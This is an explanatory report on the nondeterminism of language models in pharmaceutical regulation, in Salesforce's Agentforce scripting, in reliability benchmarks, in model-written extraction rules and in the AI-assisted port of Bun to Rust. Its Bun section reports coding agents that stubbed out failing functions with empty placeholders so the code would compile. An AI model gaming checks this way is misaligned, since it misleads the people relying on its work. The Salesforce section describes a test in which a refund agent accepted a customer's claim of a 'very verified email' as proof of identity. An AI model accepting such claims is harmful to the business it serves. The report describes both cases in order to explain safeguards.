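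If the model replaces rules instead of people, the standard can be much higher for some fields than for others. In Versteeg and colleagues' test, for example, the rules always got the dates right but often failed on the comparison treatment, so the model could have replaced them for the comparison treatment but not for the dates. The draft allows different acceptance criteria for different subgroups of the data, but it does not specify whether a gain on one field can offset a loss on another.

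Clause 4.3 requires the model to perform at least as well as the people it replaces, but does not require it to be more consistent. A language model could meet that requirement and also be more consistent than the staff, as GPT-4o was on veterinary records. The draft would still bar it, because its scope requires perfect repeatability regardless of how consistent the staff are.

### Variation that the industry already accepts

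Medicine makers already rely on processes that give varying results. Drapeau's example is the cell-based potency assay, a laboratory test that measures how strongly a medicine acts on living cells. The cells do not respond identically each time, so two tests of one sample give different numbers. Laboratories manage this by measuring the variation, setting limits for it, checking that each run works properly, and using trained staff. They can also repeat the test and average the results. If single results have a standard deviation of 8 percent, the average of four independent results has a standard deviation of 4 percent, because the standard deviation of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of tests.

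Human operators also vary. GMP requires manufacturers to train them, give them written procedures and monitor their work, but it does not require any two operators to behave identically. Pharmaceutical Online's *Controls For Retrieval-Augmented Generation In GxP* uses the example of visual inspection to make a similar argument.

A manufacturer could treat the certificate reader much the same way. It could process several hundred certificates twice to measure how often the dates change, set a limit in advance, and test the system on a fixed set of certificates every morning before using it. If the system got too many dates wrong in the morning test, the manufacturer would not use it that day.

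The comparison with an assay is imperfect, because an assay's errors mostly scatter around the true value and averaging reduces them. Averaging 4 March and 3 April gives no useful date, and voting over several runs does little when the model is almost equally likely to output either. A morning check with clearly written dates would also not test how the model reads an ambiguous one on a certificate. The manufacturer can put limits on the variation only for the kinds of document it has tested, so the test set has to include hard cases.

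Drapeau thinks the industry could manage varying output if that were the only problem, but that it is much harder to manage when combined with unknown training data, unreliable confidence signals, poor explanations and a supplier who can change the model. He therefore does not claim that language models are just another assay. He proposes testing the person and the model together. Manufacturers of sterile medicines already run a similar test, in which they fill containers with a growth medium instead of the product while operators carry out all their usual tasks. The room, the equipment and the people pass or fail as a whole.

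For a language model, the manufacturer would qualify each reviewer to use a specific version for a specific task. The test could include false references or altered facts to see whether the reviewer notices them under realistic time pressure. If the supplier changed the model, the manufacturer would have to reassess the qualification.

This answers the objection that variation makes validation impossible. But it relies heavily on the reviewer, and the incident-classification tool shows how reviewers can miss errors. Qualified staff had approved every rating because each looked plausible on its own. Bhandari found the error only by comparing several months of results by site. Suppose 10 percent of a site's incidents are normally high-risk. The chance of seeing none among 20 incidents is 0.9²⁰, or 12 percent, which is too high to raise concern. Among 60 incidents, it is 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2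 percent. Staff could not have seen that pattern in a single report, however carefully they reviewed it. Determinism would not have helped either, because the tool made its mistake consistently.

### Why regulators are cautious

The questions that regulators prepared for a 2026 expert workshop show their concerns more clearly than the draft does. EMA's workshop announcement, *Good manufacturing practice*, lists the questions. Several are about invented data and incorrect recommendations, and whether guardrails (controls that block or flag bad output) can reliably stop them. Another is about uses where a fault would be hard to detect but could seriously harm patients. A wrong retest date is one such fault, because the finished tablets could look normal.

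EMA also asked what happens when a guardrail runs on a supplier's system, outside the manufacturer's control, and how to keep the guardrail effective as the model changes. It asked experts whether there are decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough. Most of these concerns would apply equally to a language model that always gave the same output for the same input.

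Human review of AI output has already failed in practice. Drapeau reports that in April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a manufacturer a warning letter after AI-generated specifications and production records had gone into use without adequate review by its quality unit. Unlike Annex 22, the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 proposes seven steps for assessing whether a model is credible enough for a defined use.

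### From the consultation to the end of 2026

The consultation closed on 7 October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments, according to EMA (2026). Industry associations met with EMA in February 2026 and called for more flexibility, including the possible use of language models in critical applications under a strong risk-based framework. The regulators took no position at the meeting. By April, the drafting group had finished reviewing the comments. Paris (2026), reporting from an industry conference in *European GMP Regulations*, wrote that one of the main themes in the comments was that the annex should not prohibit particular technologies outright.

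In an interview for *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (O'Connell, 2026), Brendan Cuddy, the chair of the inspectors' group, said the drafting group would decide whether the text could move away from the distinction between deterministic and probabilistic models. The rules might instead be based on a model's impact on product quality and patient safety, and on how the manufacturer can reduce the risks. A probabilistic model might then be acceptable if its mistakes are easy to catch, while even a deterministic model might need strict controls if its mistakes are hard to catch.

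EMA held the workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. Speakers from three industry and professional associations were to lead all six topics on the open first day, according to EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026). The drafting group reviewed the contributions in private on the second day. The choice of speakers may have favoured the case for allowing language models, although EMA had also invited academics and other regulators. Drapeau takes the workshop as a sign that EMA is seriously reconsidering the ban, but he presents this as his own interpretation.

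The final annex has been delayed. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) set a target of giving the Commission a final text in the fourth quarter of 2026, and scheduled a meeting of the group for 25 and 26 November. In February EMA expected publication by the end of the year, but its *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, put it in early 2027. The annex was still a consultation draft on 4 November, according to Pharmaceutical Online. Neither EMA nor the Commission appears to have published a final version by early December, so it is unclear whether the ban on language models will survive.

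### Logging and consistency under the EU AI Act

The EU's general AI law, the AI Act, does not require identical outputs. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records help reconstruct what happened but do not make re-execution possible. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects. A model whose wording varies could meet that standard if its accuracy stayed steady.

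The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness but does not name medicine manufacturing, so these duties would apply to some of the banks' systems but probably not to the certificate reader. The duties were originally due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, the Digital Omnibus package, that would postpone the duties to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. At the June meeting, EMA and its partners gave Commission staff the task of working out what the final text of the package would mean for medicines.

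## Salesforce's return to scripted steps in its AI agents

The draft Annex 22 would keep language models out of critical decisions. Salesforce, which sells software for managing sales and customer service, instead uses a language model and ordinary code in the same conversation. The model talks to the customer, and the code controls the steps that must not vary. Salesforce adopted this design after trying one in which the model chose most of the steps itself.

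Businesses use Salesforce's Agentforce to set up AI agents that answer customers and act on requests such as changing an order. Vivint, an American home-security company with over two million customers, was an early user. It used Agentforce to offer support around the clock, according to Salesforce's *Vivant Brings Agentforce to Customer Service Teams* (2024).

### When the model chose the steps

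Salesforce's *Doomprompting Won't Get You Predictable AI Agents* describes how the earlier version handled a message such as "I have a problem with my order":

1. Fixed rules removed any topics that did not apply to the customer.
2. The model picked the remaining topic that best matched the message.
3. Fixed rules removed any actions that did not apply, and the model picked one of the rest, such as looking up the order.
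4. The software carried out the action and added the result to the conversation.
5. The model picked another action or, once it had enough information, wrote a reply.

A business could not guarantee that one action would follow another. It could only write instructions and, if the model did not follow them, add more with words like "always" and "only". Salesforce says agents followed such instructions 95 percent of the time, and that a 5 percent failure rate would be a "dealbreaker" for most companies in a process like order returns. Salesforce does not explain where the 95 percent figure comes from.

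The agent also kept no separate record of its progress. According to Salesforce's guide for software architects, the agent could lose details the customer had given or go back to a step the customer had already completed. Even a simple request took at least three calls to the model: one to choose a topic, one to choose an action and one to write the reply.

### What executives said in December 2025

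In December 2025 The Information reported that Salesforce executives were telling customers that Agentforce sometimes worked better when it relied less on language models. Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice president of product marketing, said the company had "more trust in the LLM a year ago", as quoted by Morgan, in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*

Wallstreetcn's *"Illusions" affect "reliability"!* (2025) summarises the faults in the report. Muralidhar Krishnaprasad, Agentforce's chief technology officer, said that models given more than eight instructions began to omit some. Vivint had told its agent to send a satisfaction survey after every conversation, but the agent sometimes did not, for unexplained reasons. Vivint and Salesforce then set up "deterministic triggers" that sent the survey every time.

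Agents also lost track of their task, a problem that Phil Mui, who leads Agentforce's software engineering, calls goal drift. In *Agentforce's Agent Graph*, he gives the example of a home builder's agent helping a customer fill in an enquiry form. If the customer asks about the weather in Austin, the agent may never get back to the form.

Business readers took the report as evidence that companies had oversold generative AI, while software engineers mostly said it was not news, according to a follow-up by The Information. Salesforce disputed that it was retreating. A spokesperson said the company was only being more intentional about how it used language models, according to The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*. Madhav Thattai, the chief operating officer of Salesforce AI, told Morgan that models remained essential for conversation and flexible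 reasoning, but that they could become less consistent as processes grew more complex. He said "90% consistency is not okay" in finance or healthcare.

These statements are compatible with the original report. Salesforce kept the models but stopped leaving certain decisions to them.

### One refund under both designs

In *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable*, Mui describes a test at Salesforce in early 2025 that shows why instructions alone were not enough. An engineer trying to trick an early refund agent gave it "my very valid and very verified email". The agent accepted this phrase as proof of identity and prepared to issue the refund. The model had to interpret the rule about checking identity, just as it interprets any other text.

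In the new design, generally available since February 2026, the business writes the process in a language called Agent Script. A script can contain code and instructions for the model. Salesforce's software turns the script into an Agent Graph, a map of tasks and the permitted moves between them. Another program, the Atlas Reasoning Engine, follows the map. It runs the code itself and calls the model only at tasks that contain instructions for the model.

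Suppose a shop checks identity by sending a code to the email address on file. A simplified script, not in the exact syntax, might be:

```
At the start:
    verified = false
    refunded = false

Before each call to the model:
    if the customer has entered the right code:  verified = true
    if verified:  look up the order and its delivery date

Actions the model may choose:
    send_code
    issue_refund    available when verified, delivered within
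                    the last 30 days, and not refunded

After issue_refund:
    refunded = true

Instructions for the model:
    Ask for the order number. Explain the decision kindly.
```

If the customer now mentions a "very verified email", `verified` stays false because nobody has entered the code. The platform then leaves `issue_refund` off the model's list of available actions, so the model cannot issue the refund even if it treats the customer as verified.

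| Step | Earlier design | With this script |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise a refund request | Model | Model |
| Check identity | Model decides whether to do it | Code requires it |
| Look up the order | Model decides when to do it | Code does it after the identity check |
| Apply the 30-day limit | Model interprets an instruction | Code compares dates |
| Issue the refund | Model can choose it at any time | Model can choose it only after the checks |
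| Write the reply | Model | Model |

The variables keep their values throughout the conversation. If the customer asks about the weather, the model can answer, and `verified` will still show whether the identity check is complete. Every variable starts at a known value, so the refund is blocked by default.

Agentforce also records session traces, which show engineers which part of the agent took which action and where the process departed from the plan. These traces help reconstruct what happened, but an auditor would also need the full text sent to the model, and Mui does not specify whether a trace includes it.

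The architects' guide warns of two mistakes in such a script. If the model is allowed to set `verified` itself, the engineer's trick could work again. If the script does not set `refunded` to true, the action stays available and the model might refund the customer twice.

### Three problems with different remedies

The complaints about Agentforce involve three different problems: variation between runs, failure to follow instructions, and drift within a long conversation. The public debate treated all three as one problem, the randomness of language models.

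Steps scripted as code give the same result on every run, as long as the data is the same, but the model's remaining decisions can still vary. A model usually still decides which part of the agent should handle a message, so the same complaint about a refund might go to billing on one run and to returns on another. Salesforce often uses smaller models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, for this sorting. Their output is a short answer, which should vary less than a long reply.

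Vivint's missing surveys may not have been caused by variation between runs. Every customer's conversation was different, and the agent might have skipped the survey every time it received a particular conversation. In that case, a batch-invariant server would not have fixed the problem. The agent did not follow an instruction, and scripting fixes this if code can carry out the instruction. The script has to send the survey itself, because a rule that only limits the model's choices, like the one on refunds, would not ensure that the survey is sent.

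Even then, the developer has to put the command in the right place. Agent Script has a block of code that runs after the model replies, but the platform skips it when the model shows the customer the result of certain actions directly, so a survey command placed there may not run. The architects' guide recommends moving essential code to the start of the next part of the agent. Code there runs again after every message and every completed action, so a customer could receive several surveys unless a variable records that one has been sent. Both mistakes are ordinary programming errors that recur until someone fixes them.

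Some instructions are too vague to write as code. Salesforce's own service agent once recommended competitors' products to customers, according to Salesforce's *The "Intern" in the Machine*. The company then strictly forbade it to mention any other company's product, but this kept the agent from helping customers who wanted to connect Salesforce to other software. A looser instruction to act in the customer's best interest while remaining a Salesforce employee worked. This instruction again relies on the model's judgment, which may vary from one run to the next.

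Drift is an agent's gradual loss of its original purpose. Saved variables help an agent resume a half-finished form because they show which fields are still empty. They help less when the agent stays on its task but does it badly. Salesforce also uses "drift" to describe an agent that quizzed its sales staff on new products and began asking about minor technical details in long documents. A variable can record which question the agent has reached, but not whether the question was worth asking. Salesforce says that adding "the right controls" fixed the quiz, but does not describe them.

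### How variation builds up over many steps

Small differences add up over an agent's decisions much as token flips do over a long text. If two runs that have matched so far also match on the next decision with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* decisions match is

$$p^n$$

If an agent makes 20 decisions and each has a 0.99 probability of being repeated on a rerun, the probability that the rerun takes the same path is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent, so nearly one rerun in five would take a different path.

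| Each decision repeats | 5 decisions | 10 decisions | 20 decisions | 33 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 77% | 60% | 36% | 18% |
| 99% of the time | 95% | 90% | 82% | 72% |
| 99.9% of the time | 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 97% |

These lengths are realistic. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) includes 97 simulated requests to a bank's customer service. The requests needed an average of 9.5 tool calls each, and the longest needed 33.

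Scripting makes the agent more repeatable without improving the model, because fewer decisions can vary. If code takes over 15 of the 20 decisions, only five can vary, and the whole path repeats 95 percent of the time. The gain depends on which decisions the code takes over. If 15 decisions were already 99.9 percent repeatable and the other five only 96.4 percent, the path would again repeat about 82 percent of the time, but scripting the 15 stable decisions would raise this only to 83 percent.

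*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) compared repeated runs of agents that call tools. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the sequence of tools scored 0.87 and the inputs the agents gave those tools scored 0.69. A script that fixed only the order of the steps would therefore leave the model to choose the inputs, which varied more.

Agent Script can also set the inputs. In Salesforce's example of a bank transfer, the script takes the two account numbers and the amount from saved variables, and checks the amount against the transfer limit and the balance. But the model presumably still has to extract the amount from the customer's message. If it read "fifteen hundred" as 15,000 and the account held enough money, the transfer could pass both checks. Asking the customer to confirm the amount on a form would avoid this.

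An agent may take different steps and still reach the same decision, as in Khatchadourian's tests on financial cases. A shop that only needs the right refund can tolerate this variation, but an auditor who has to confirm that every customer went through the same checks cannot.

### Measuring success on every attempt

Most benchmarks report how often an agent succeeds on a single try. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced a stricter measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all *k* attempts at the same task. They worked at Sierra, which also sells customer-service agents.

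In τ-bench, one model plays a customer with hidden wishes, and the agent has to help without breaking the company's rules. A program then compares the final database with the correct one and checks that the agent gave the customer the required information. The agent's wording can otherwise vary.

If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts at a task, the estimate of pass^k for that task is

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

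Pass^*k* is the share of possible groups of *k* attempts in which every attempt succeeded. With six successes in eight attempts, pass^1 is 75 percent. Of the 70 ways to choose four of those attempts, 15 contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or 21 percent. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

The next table includes Yao and colleagues' original result, two results on the simulated bank requests from Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026), and two from CAR-bench's *Dev Set Leaderboard*, which covers different tasks.

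| Test | Model | One attempt | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, 2024 | GPT-4o | 61% | 25% (of 8) |
| Banking, March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% (of 4) |
| Banking, later in 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% (of 4) |
| CAR-bench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 67% | 58% (of 3) |
| CAR-bench | GPT-5.2 | 68% | 53% (of 3) |

On CAR-bench, GPT-5.2 does slightly better on one attempt but worse on three, so a business that looked only at the usual single-attempt score might pick the less dependable model.

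Failures were also concentrated in certain tasks. If GPT-4o had been 61 percent likely to pass each retail task, it would have passed all eight attempts only 2 percent of the time (0.61⁸). The actual figure was 25 percent, so it handled some tasks reliably and others hardly ever.

GPT-5.5 is more consistent than GPT-5.2 as well as more accurate. The chance that three more attempts will succeed after one success, which is pass^4 divided by pass^1, rose from 36 percent for GPT-5.2 to 55 percent for GPT-5.5. Sierra also changed how the agents searched the bank's documents between the two tests, so the change of model may not explain the whole increase. GPT-5.2 was not the most reliable model in March, when the best pass^4 in any set-up was 13.4 percent.

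pass^k does not measure determinism directly. An agent that fails a task in the same way every time is perfectly repeatable but scores zero on it. The simulated customer also words its messages differently each time, so some failures come from a changed input.

### Independent tests and the vendor's claims

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent's consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. The Princeton researchers ran 15 models five times per task on airline customer service and on general office and research tasks, with the temperature set to zero where the model allowed it.

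Accuracy improved much more than reliability over 24 months of model releases. Agents mostly chose the same kinds of action from run to run, but the order of those actions varied more. In the airline test, the most common violations were wrong charges or refunds. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

In a March 2026 version of Princeton's airline results, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the top agent solved 83.1 percent of tasks and scored 0.77 for consistent outcomes. Another agent solved 78.5 percent but scored 0.50. An agent that solved 32.1 percent scored 0.69, largely because it kept failing the same tasks.

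These tests support Salesforce's diagnosis that models are inconsistent when they choose their own steps. None of them tested Agentforce, so they do not show how well Salesforce's remedy works. Nearly all the evidence on that comes from Salesforce itself. Salesforce's *Agentforce helps Vivint deliver seamless customer service day and night* credits the product with reducing calls and saving millions a year. These results do not show that the agent follows its process, because an agent that skipped every survey could also reduce calls.

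Mui's articles and the architects' guide do not report how often a process took the same path before and after scripting. Code does run every time, but that does not show how much the model's share of the work still varies. A customer could measure this by running a few hundred stored refund conversations several times each, with and without the scripted steps, and comparing the identity checks, the refund amounts and the final state of the accounts.

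### Could better models make scripts unnecessary?

Salesforce expects scripts to become less strict. *The "Intern" in the Machine* compares today's agents to interns, who start with a script and get more freedom as they prove reliable.

Some results support this view. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 99.3 percent of simulated customer service tasks for a telephone company, according to LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*. The limit of about eight instructions that Krishnaprasad described in 2025 may no longer apply to current models. On the harder banking tasks in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, the best model scored 51.3 percent on a single run by the start of December 2026, twice the best score in March.

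Some of the remaining failures may come from errors in the benchmarks. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), experts reviewed 496 tasks from four benchmarks of tool use, including a later version of τ-bench, and disagreed with the automatic grading on 18.5 percent. Missing information explains only a minority of the failures on the banking tasks. When Shi and colleagues gave agents the necessary documents, the best one succeeded only 39.7 percent of the time, compared with 25.5 percent when agents had to find the documents themselves.

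A better model offers little benefit for a step that code can express exactly. If Vivint's agent had one conversation with each of the company's 2.5 million customers and sent the survey 99.9 percent of the time, 2,500 customers would not receive it. A line of code would send it to all of them, and it costs less and runs faster than a call to a model. Better models are more useful for decisions that code handles badly, such as when to mention a competitor's product, and a business can remove rules for those decisions as the model improves.

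Scripts also take work to write and maintain. Mui points out that traditional decision trees break when a customer says something the designers didn't foresee, and that a new product line can mean rewriting many rules. Agentforce reduces some of this work by using AI to help write the script. A business can type "Always run account lookup immediately", and the editor can turn this into Agent Script, which someone can check before any customer is affected.

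## Using the model to write the rules instead of running it on every record

In Agentforce, a model can turn a plain-English instruction into a script that ordinary code then follows. Similarly, for data extraction, a model can read some example documents and write regexes or a short program to process them. Once people and tests have checked the rules, they run unchanged on every record without the model. The model might write different rules if asked again, but the deployed ones stay the same. People can read, test and correct them as they would hand-written rules, which is why *Metadata-Driven AI* (2026) describes code of this kind as its own explanation.

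In *Compiled AI*, Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared running a model on every request with having it write code once. The task was to convert plain-English requests into calls to the right software function. Running Claude Opus 4.5 directly used 552 tokens per request. Having it write code used 9,600 tokens once and none afterwards, so the code used fewer tokens overall after about 17 requests (9,600 / 552 ≈ 17.4). The code gave the same output on every rerun, while the model did so 95 percent of the time at a temperature of zero. In 16 of 400 cases, the code ran without an error but returned wrong values, which only a comparison with known answers caught before deployment.

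### How RuleChef proposes, tests and edits rules

Kovács, Verdha and Recski (2026), in *RuleChef*, present open-source software that manages this process. Their main test used decisions of the European Court of Human Rights, in which the rules had to find eight types of personal information, such as names, dates and case numbers. The researchers supplied 1,000 short passages in which people had marked the right answers. RuleChef then works in steps:

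1. The software sets aside a fifth of the passages as a test.
2. A model (here Kimi K2.6) receives a description of the task and some of the other passages, and proposes regexes.
3. Ordinary code discards any regex that has invalid syntax or matches almost any text.
4. The code runs the remaining rules on the passages that the model may see, and groups the errors into missed items, false matches and items of the wrong type.
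5. The model receives examples from each group and proposes new or changed rules.
6. The code keeps a change only if it does not lower the F1 score on the test passages, or if it raises precision.
7. Steps 4 to 6 repeat, three times in the main experiment.

If two rules with the same priority disagree about a piece of text, the software applies the one with the better record on the test passages. To allow for small samples, it scores each rule by the lower limit of the Wilson interval, the formula that Khatchadourian and Franco used at IBM. With a 95 percent interval, a rule that was right both times it matched scores 34 percent, while one that was right 95 times out of 100 scores 89 percent and takes precedence.

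People can edit the rules or comment on them. One rule for finding quantities also matched case numbers such as 1432/03. The researchers told the model in one sentence never to match that pattern, and commented on two other rules. The repair took two calls to the model and 92 seconds, and raised the F1 score for quantities from 5.7 to 35.6 out of 100. It also lowered the score for demographic details from 40.4 to 37.7, although nobody had commented on those rules. Fixed rules give the same score every time on the same passages, so the edit must have changed how the rules handled demographic details. This is a reason to rerun the whole test after even a small edit.

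### How well the rules worked

Kovács and colleagues compared several versions of the procedure. Their F1 scores separate information with a regular format, such as dates and case numbers, from information defined by its meaning, such as names and places:

| Procedure | Regular format | Defined by meaning | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round of writing | 74.2 | 7.4 | 31 |
| Repeated changes, no test before keeping them | 63.2 | 38.2 | 38 |
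| Repeated changes, kept only if they pass the test | 83.5 | 44.4 | 36 |
| As above, with a model directing 3 rounds | 80.9 | 35.9 | 21 |
| As above, with a model directing 8 rounds | 81.7 | 47.8 | 9 |

Without the test on set-aside passages, repeated changes made the rules for regular formats worse, because the model wrote patterns that fitted the errors it had just seen. Adding the test raised the score for those formats by 20 points.

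The smaller differences are less certain. The researchers ran each version once, on one fixed division of the data. When they repeated some runs, the scores for regular formats varied by about 3 points in either direction. Variation of that size could explain the gap between 83.5 and 80.9, but not the 20-point gain. A company could run the procedure several times and keep the best set of rules. It would then need fresh documents to measure their accuracy, because the best of several scores is partly luck.

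For regular formats, the rules had a higher F1 score than the same model run directly on each passage. For information defined by meaning, running the model directly worked better overall, though the rules made fewer false matches. The rules took 0.6 milliseconds per document and the model about 1.5 seconds, so a million documents processed one after another would take ten minutes with the rules and about 17 days with the model. Writing the rules took about 12 minutes and fewer than 20 calls to the model.

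On 127 complete court decisions, 22 rules found 83 percent of the details that directly identify someone and 72 percent of all personal details. A neural network trained for this task found 92 percent of all personal details. The rules missed too many details for a court to rely on them alone to anonymize decisions for publication, even if they ran consistently.

In another test, RuleChef sorted 200 questions from bank customers by topic. Its 126 rules assigned topics to 125 questions, 122 of them correctly, and left the other 75 unsorted. A model run directly on all 200 questions got 196 right. If the bank sent the 75 unsorted questions to that model, the combined system would make between three and seven mistakes, depending on how many of the model's four mistakes were among those 75.

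RuleChef can also learn from a model's past answers instead of human labels. After 50 such answers, its rules covered about half the questions and were right on 96 percent of those. This method suits a company that already runs a model on live traffic, but the rules may copy the model's errors.

### A rule for the new supplier's invoice

Suppose the accounts department asks a model to write a date rule for the new supplier's invoice, which has the lines "Issued 3 April 2026" and "Pay by 3 May 2026". The model proposes:

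```
(\d{1,2} [A-Z][a-z]+ \d{4})
```

This matches one or two digits followed by a capitalised word and four digits, and the program takes the first match. It correctly returns 3 April 2026 for the new invoice.

The department plans to try new rules before old ones, so it first runs this rule on its stored invoices. Invoice 20417 prints the invoice date as 03/04/2026, which the pattern does not match, and the due date as 3 May 2026, which it does. The rule returns the due date, and the regression test fails. The model receives this failure and proposes a stricter rule:

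```
Issued (\d{1,2} [A-Z][a-z]+ \d{4})
```

The new rule finds the right date on the new invoice. It finds nothing on invoice 20417, so the older rule still supplies the date for that invoice. A developer can read the new rule, approve it and add the new invoice to the regression set.

Invoices that match no rule go to the model for extraction, or to a clerk. If the rules cover 95 percent of a million invoices, 50,000 remain. At the rate that Versteeg and colleagues measured for changes in meaning, about 835 of the dates extracted from them would change on a rerun if the model handled them all, compared with 16,700 if it read every invoice. The number could be higher than 835, because the remaining invoices are probably the unusual ones. When a layout recurs among them, the model can write a rule for it.

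An invoice that matches the wrong rule never reaches the model or the clerk, so a strict pattern that sometimes fails to match is safer than a loose one that always matches.

### Turning a model's reading of security logs into regexes

Security logs are a natural use for this design, because computers produce far too many log lines for a large model to read. Ghosh, Klair and colleagues (2026), in *An End-to-End Framework for Functionality-Embedded Provenance Graph Construction and Threat Interpretation*, describe a system called Auto-Prov that reads a few lines of each kind and writes regexes for the rest. Here is an invented log line:

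```
10:42:07 pid=4312 winword.exe WRITE C:\Reports\q1.docx
```

Auto-Prov first groups log lines with similar formats. GPT-4o then reads a few lines from each group and records which program did what to which file, and when. It does not always get the direction of an action right, so the system queries it seven times and keeps the most common answer. Llama 3, a smaller model, then writes a regex for each field, and the regex has to return the value GPT-4o found. For the program's name, it might write `pid=\d+\s+(\S+)`, which returns `winword.exe`. The system stores the regexes in a database and runs them on all the logs. When lines in a new format arrive, it writes new rules for them.

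The finished rules supply the data for a graph of programs, files and network addresses, which detection programs search for signs of an attack. Ghosh and colleagues used AUC-ROC to measure how well this works. AUC-ROC is the chance that an attack gets a higher suspicion score than normal activity, so an AUC-ROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On one set of logs, the average over four detection programs rose from 0.68 with hand-written rules to 0.86 with Auto-Prov. On a less structured set, the average over two programs rose from 0.50 to 0.65.

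Most of that gain probably came from the labels Auto-Prov gives each program and file to describe its purpose, such as "document editor", rather than from the regexes. When the researchers removed these labels for one detection program on the first set of logs, its average score fell from 0.89 to 0.62. The hand-written rules scored 0.56, so the model-written rules were somewhat better in that test.

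The paper does not report what share of log lines the regexes matched, how often the extracted values were right, or what the system cost to run. The choice of model also mattered, since Llama 3 wrote usable rules for every kind of log but DeepSeek-R1 did not produce a usable set. Each regex has to reproduce GPT-4o's output, so an error in that output can become a rule that repeats it on millions of lines.

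### Storing past answers

Auto-Prov queries Llama 3 for a file's purpose only once, stores the label under the file's name, and reuses it whenever the name appears again. Any company can cache a model's answers this way. Its software computes a hash of the full input and looks it up in a table. If the hash is there, the software returns the stored answer. Otherwise, it calls the model and stores the reply.

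Storing each answer under a hash of its input gives exact repeats, even with a hosted model that has no seed or temperature setting, and the stored answers remain usable after the model is retired. But the software can reuse an answer only if the input is identical. If the supplier resends invoice 20417 with the word "REMINDER" at the top, the hash changes and the request goes to the model, which may now read the date as 4 March. An extra space or a new scan of the same page can have the same effect. A regex that looks for "Invoice date:" would ignore these differences.

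Software can reduce the problem by standardising inputs before it computes the hash. Auto-Prov removes version numbers from folder names, so a routine update does not require a new label. The company has to choose carefully what to remove. Collapsing repeated spaces in an invoice is usually harmless, but removing its digits could give every invoice from one supplier the same stored answer.

A cache also repeats wrong answers until someone deletes them. The hash should cover the prompt and the model's version as well as the document, or the software will keep returning old answers after a developer corrects the prompt.

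### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

A model can also rewrite an entire program. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a widely used program that runs and packages JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. He wanted the change because Rust's compiler catches many of the memory errors that had crashed Bun. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig and that the work took 11 days. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025.

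Sumner spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust. After a trial on three files, he had Claude translate all 1,448, with about 64 copies running at once. One copy translated each file, two others looked for faults, and a fourth fixed them. The new code followed the structure of the old so closely that engineers could read the two side by side. Claude then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors.

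The main evidence that the new program behaves like the old one is Bun's test suite. The tests are in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so the same tests worked on both versions. On Linux the suite had 60,624 tests, which made about 1.39 million checks. Over two days, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on all six platforms. He had not deleted or skipped any tests, and he checked that they were running. At public prices, using the model would have cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

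The choice of check affected what the agents produced. When Sumner asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders, so the code compiled but did not do the work. He had to change the instructions to stop this.

After the merge, users and developers found 19 regressions, things that had worked in the old version and failed in the new one. Many came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. This is a simplified example:

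```
Zig:    assert(insertStale(file) == expected)
Rust:   debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected)
```

Both lines add a file to a list and check the result. In Zig, the line runs in every version of the program. The debugging version in Rust worked, but Rust leaves the line out of the release version, so the file never reached the list and part of the development server failed.

In another case, the translated code used a placeholder block size of 64 instead of 2,048. This lowered the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded that limit, but presumably none of the tests did. Sumner says the team has fixed all 19 regressions, and that the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one.

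Few companies have a test suite like Bun's for their old software. In *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely's conditions for repeating the project include an extremely robust test suite, a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, and a willingness to spend a lot on tokens.

### Running the old and new programs side by side

Running the old and new programs on real inputs can reveal differences that tests miss, because tests cover only the situations someone thought of. Kling (2026) describes doing this in *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*. He used AI tools to port part of the Ladybird web browser from C++ to Rust. That part turns JavaScript into simpler instructions for the browser to carry out. Kling required the new code to produce exactly the same bytes as the old code, and it did, with no regressions in 52,898 standard tests and 12,461 of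 Ladybird's own.

Kling then browsed the web with both versions running at once, while the software compared their output for every piece of JavaScript. According to Ladybird (2026), other developers can turn on the same comparison with one setting, or return to the old code with another.

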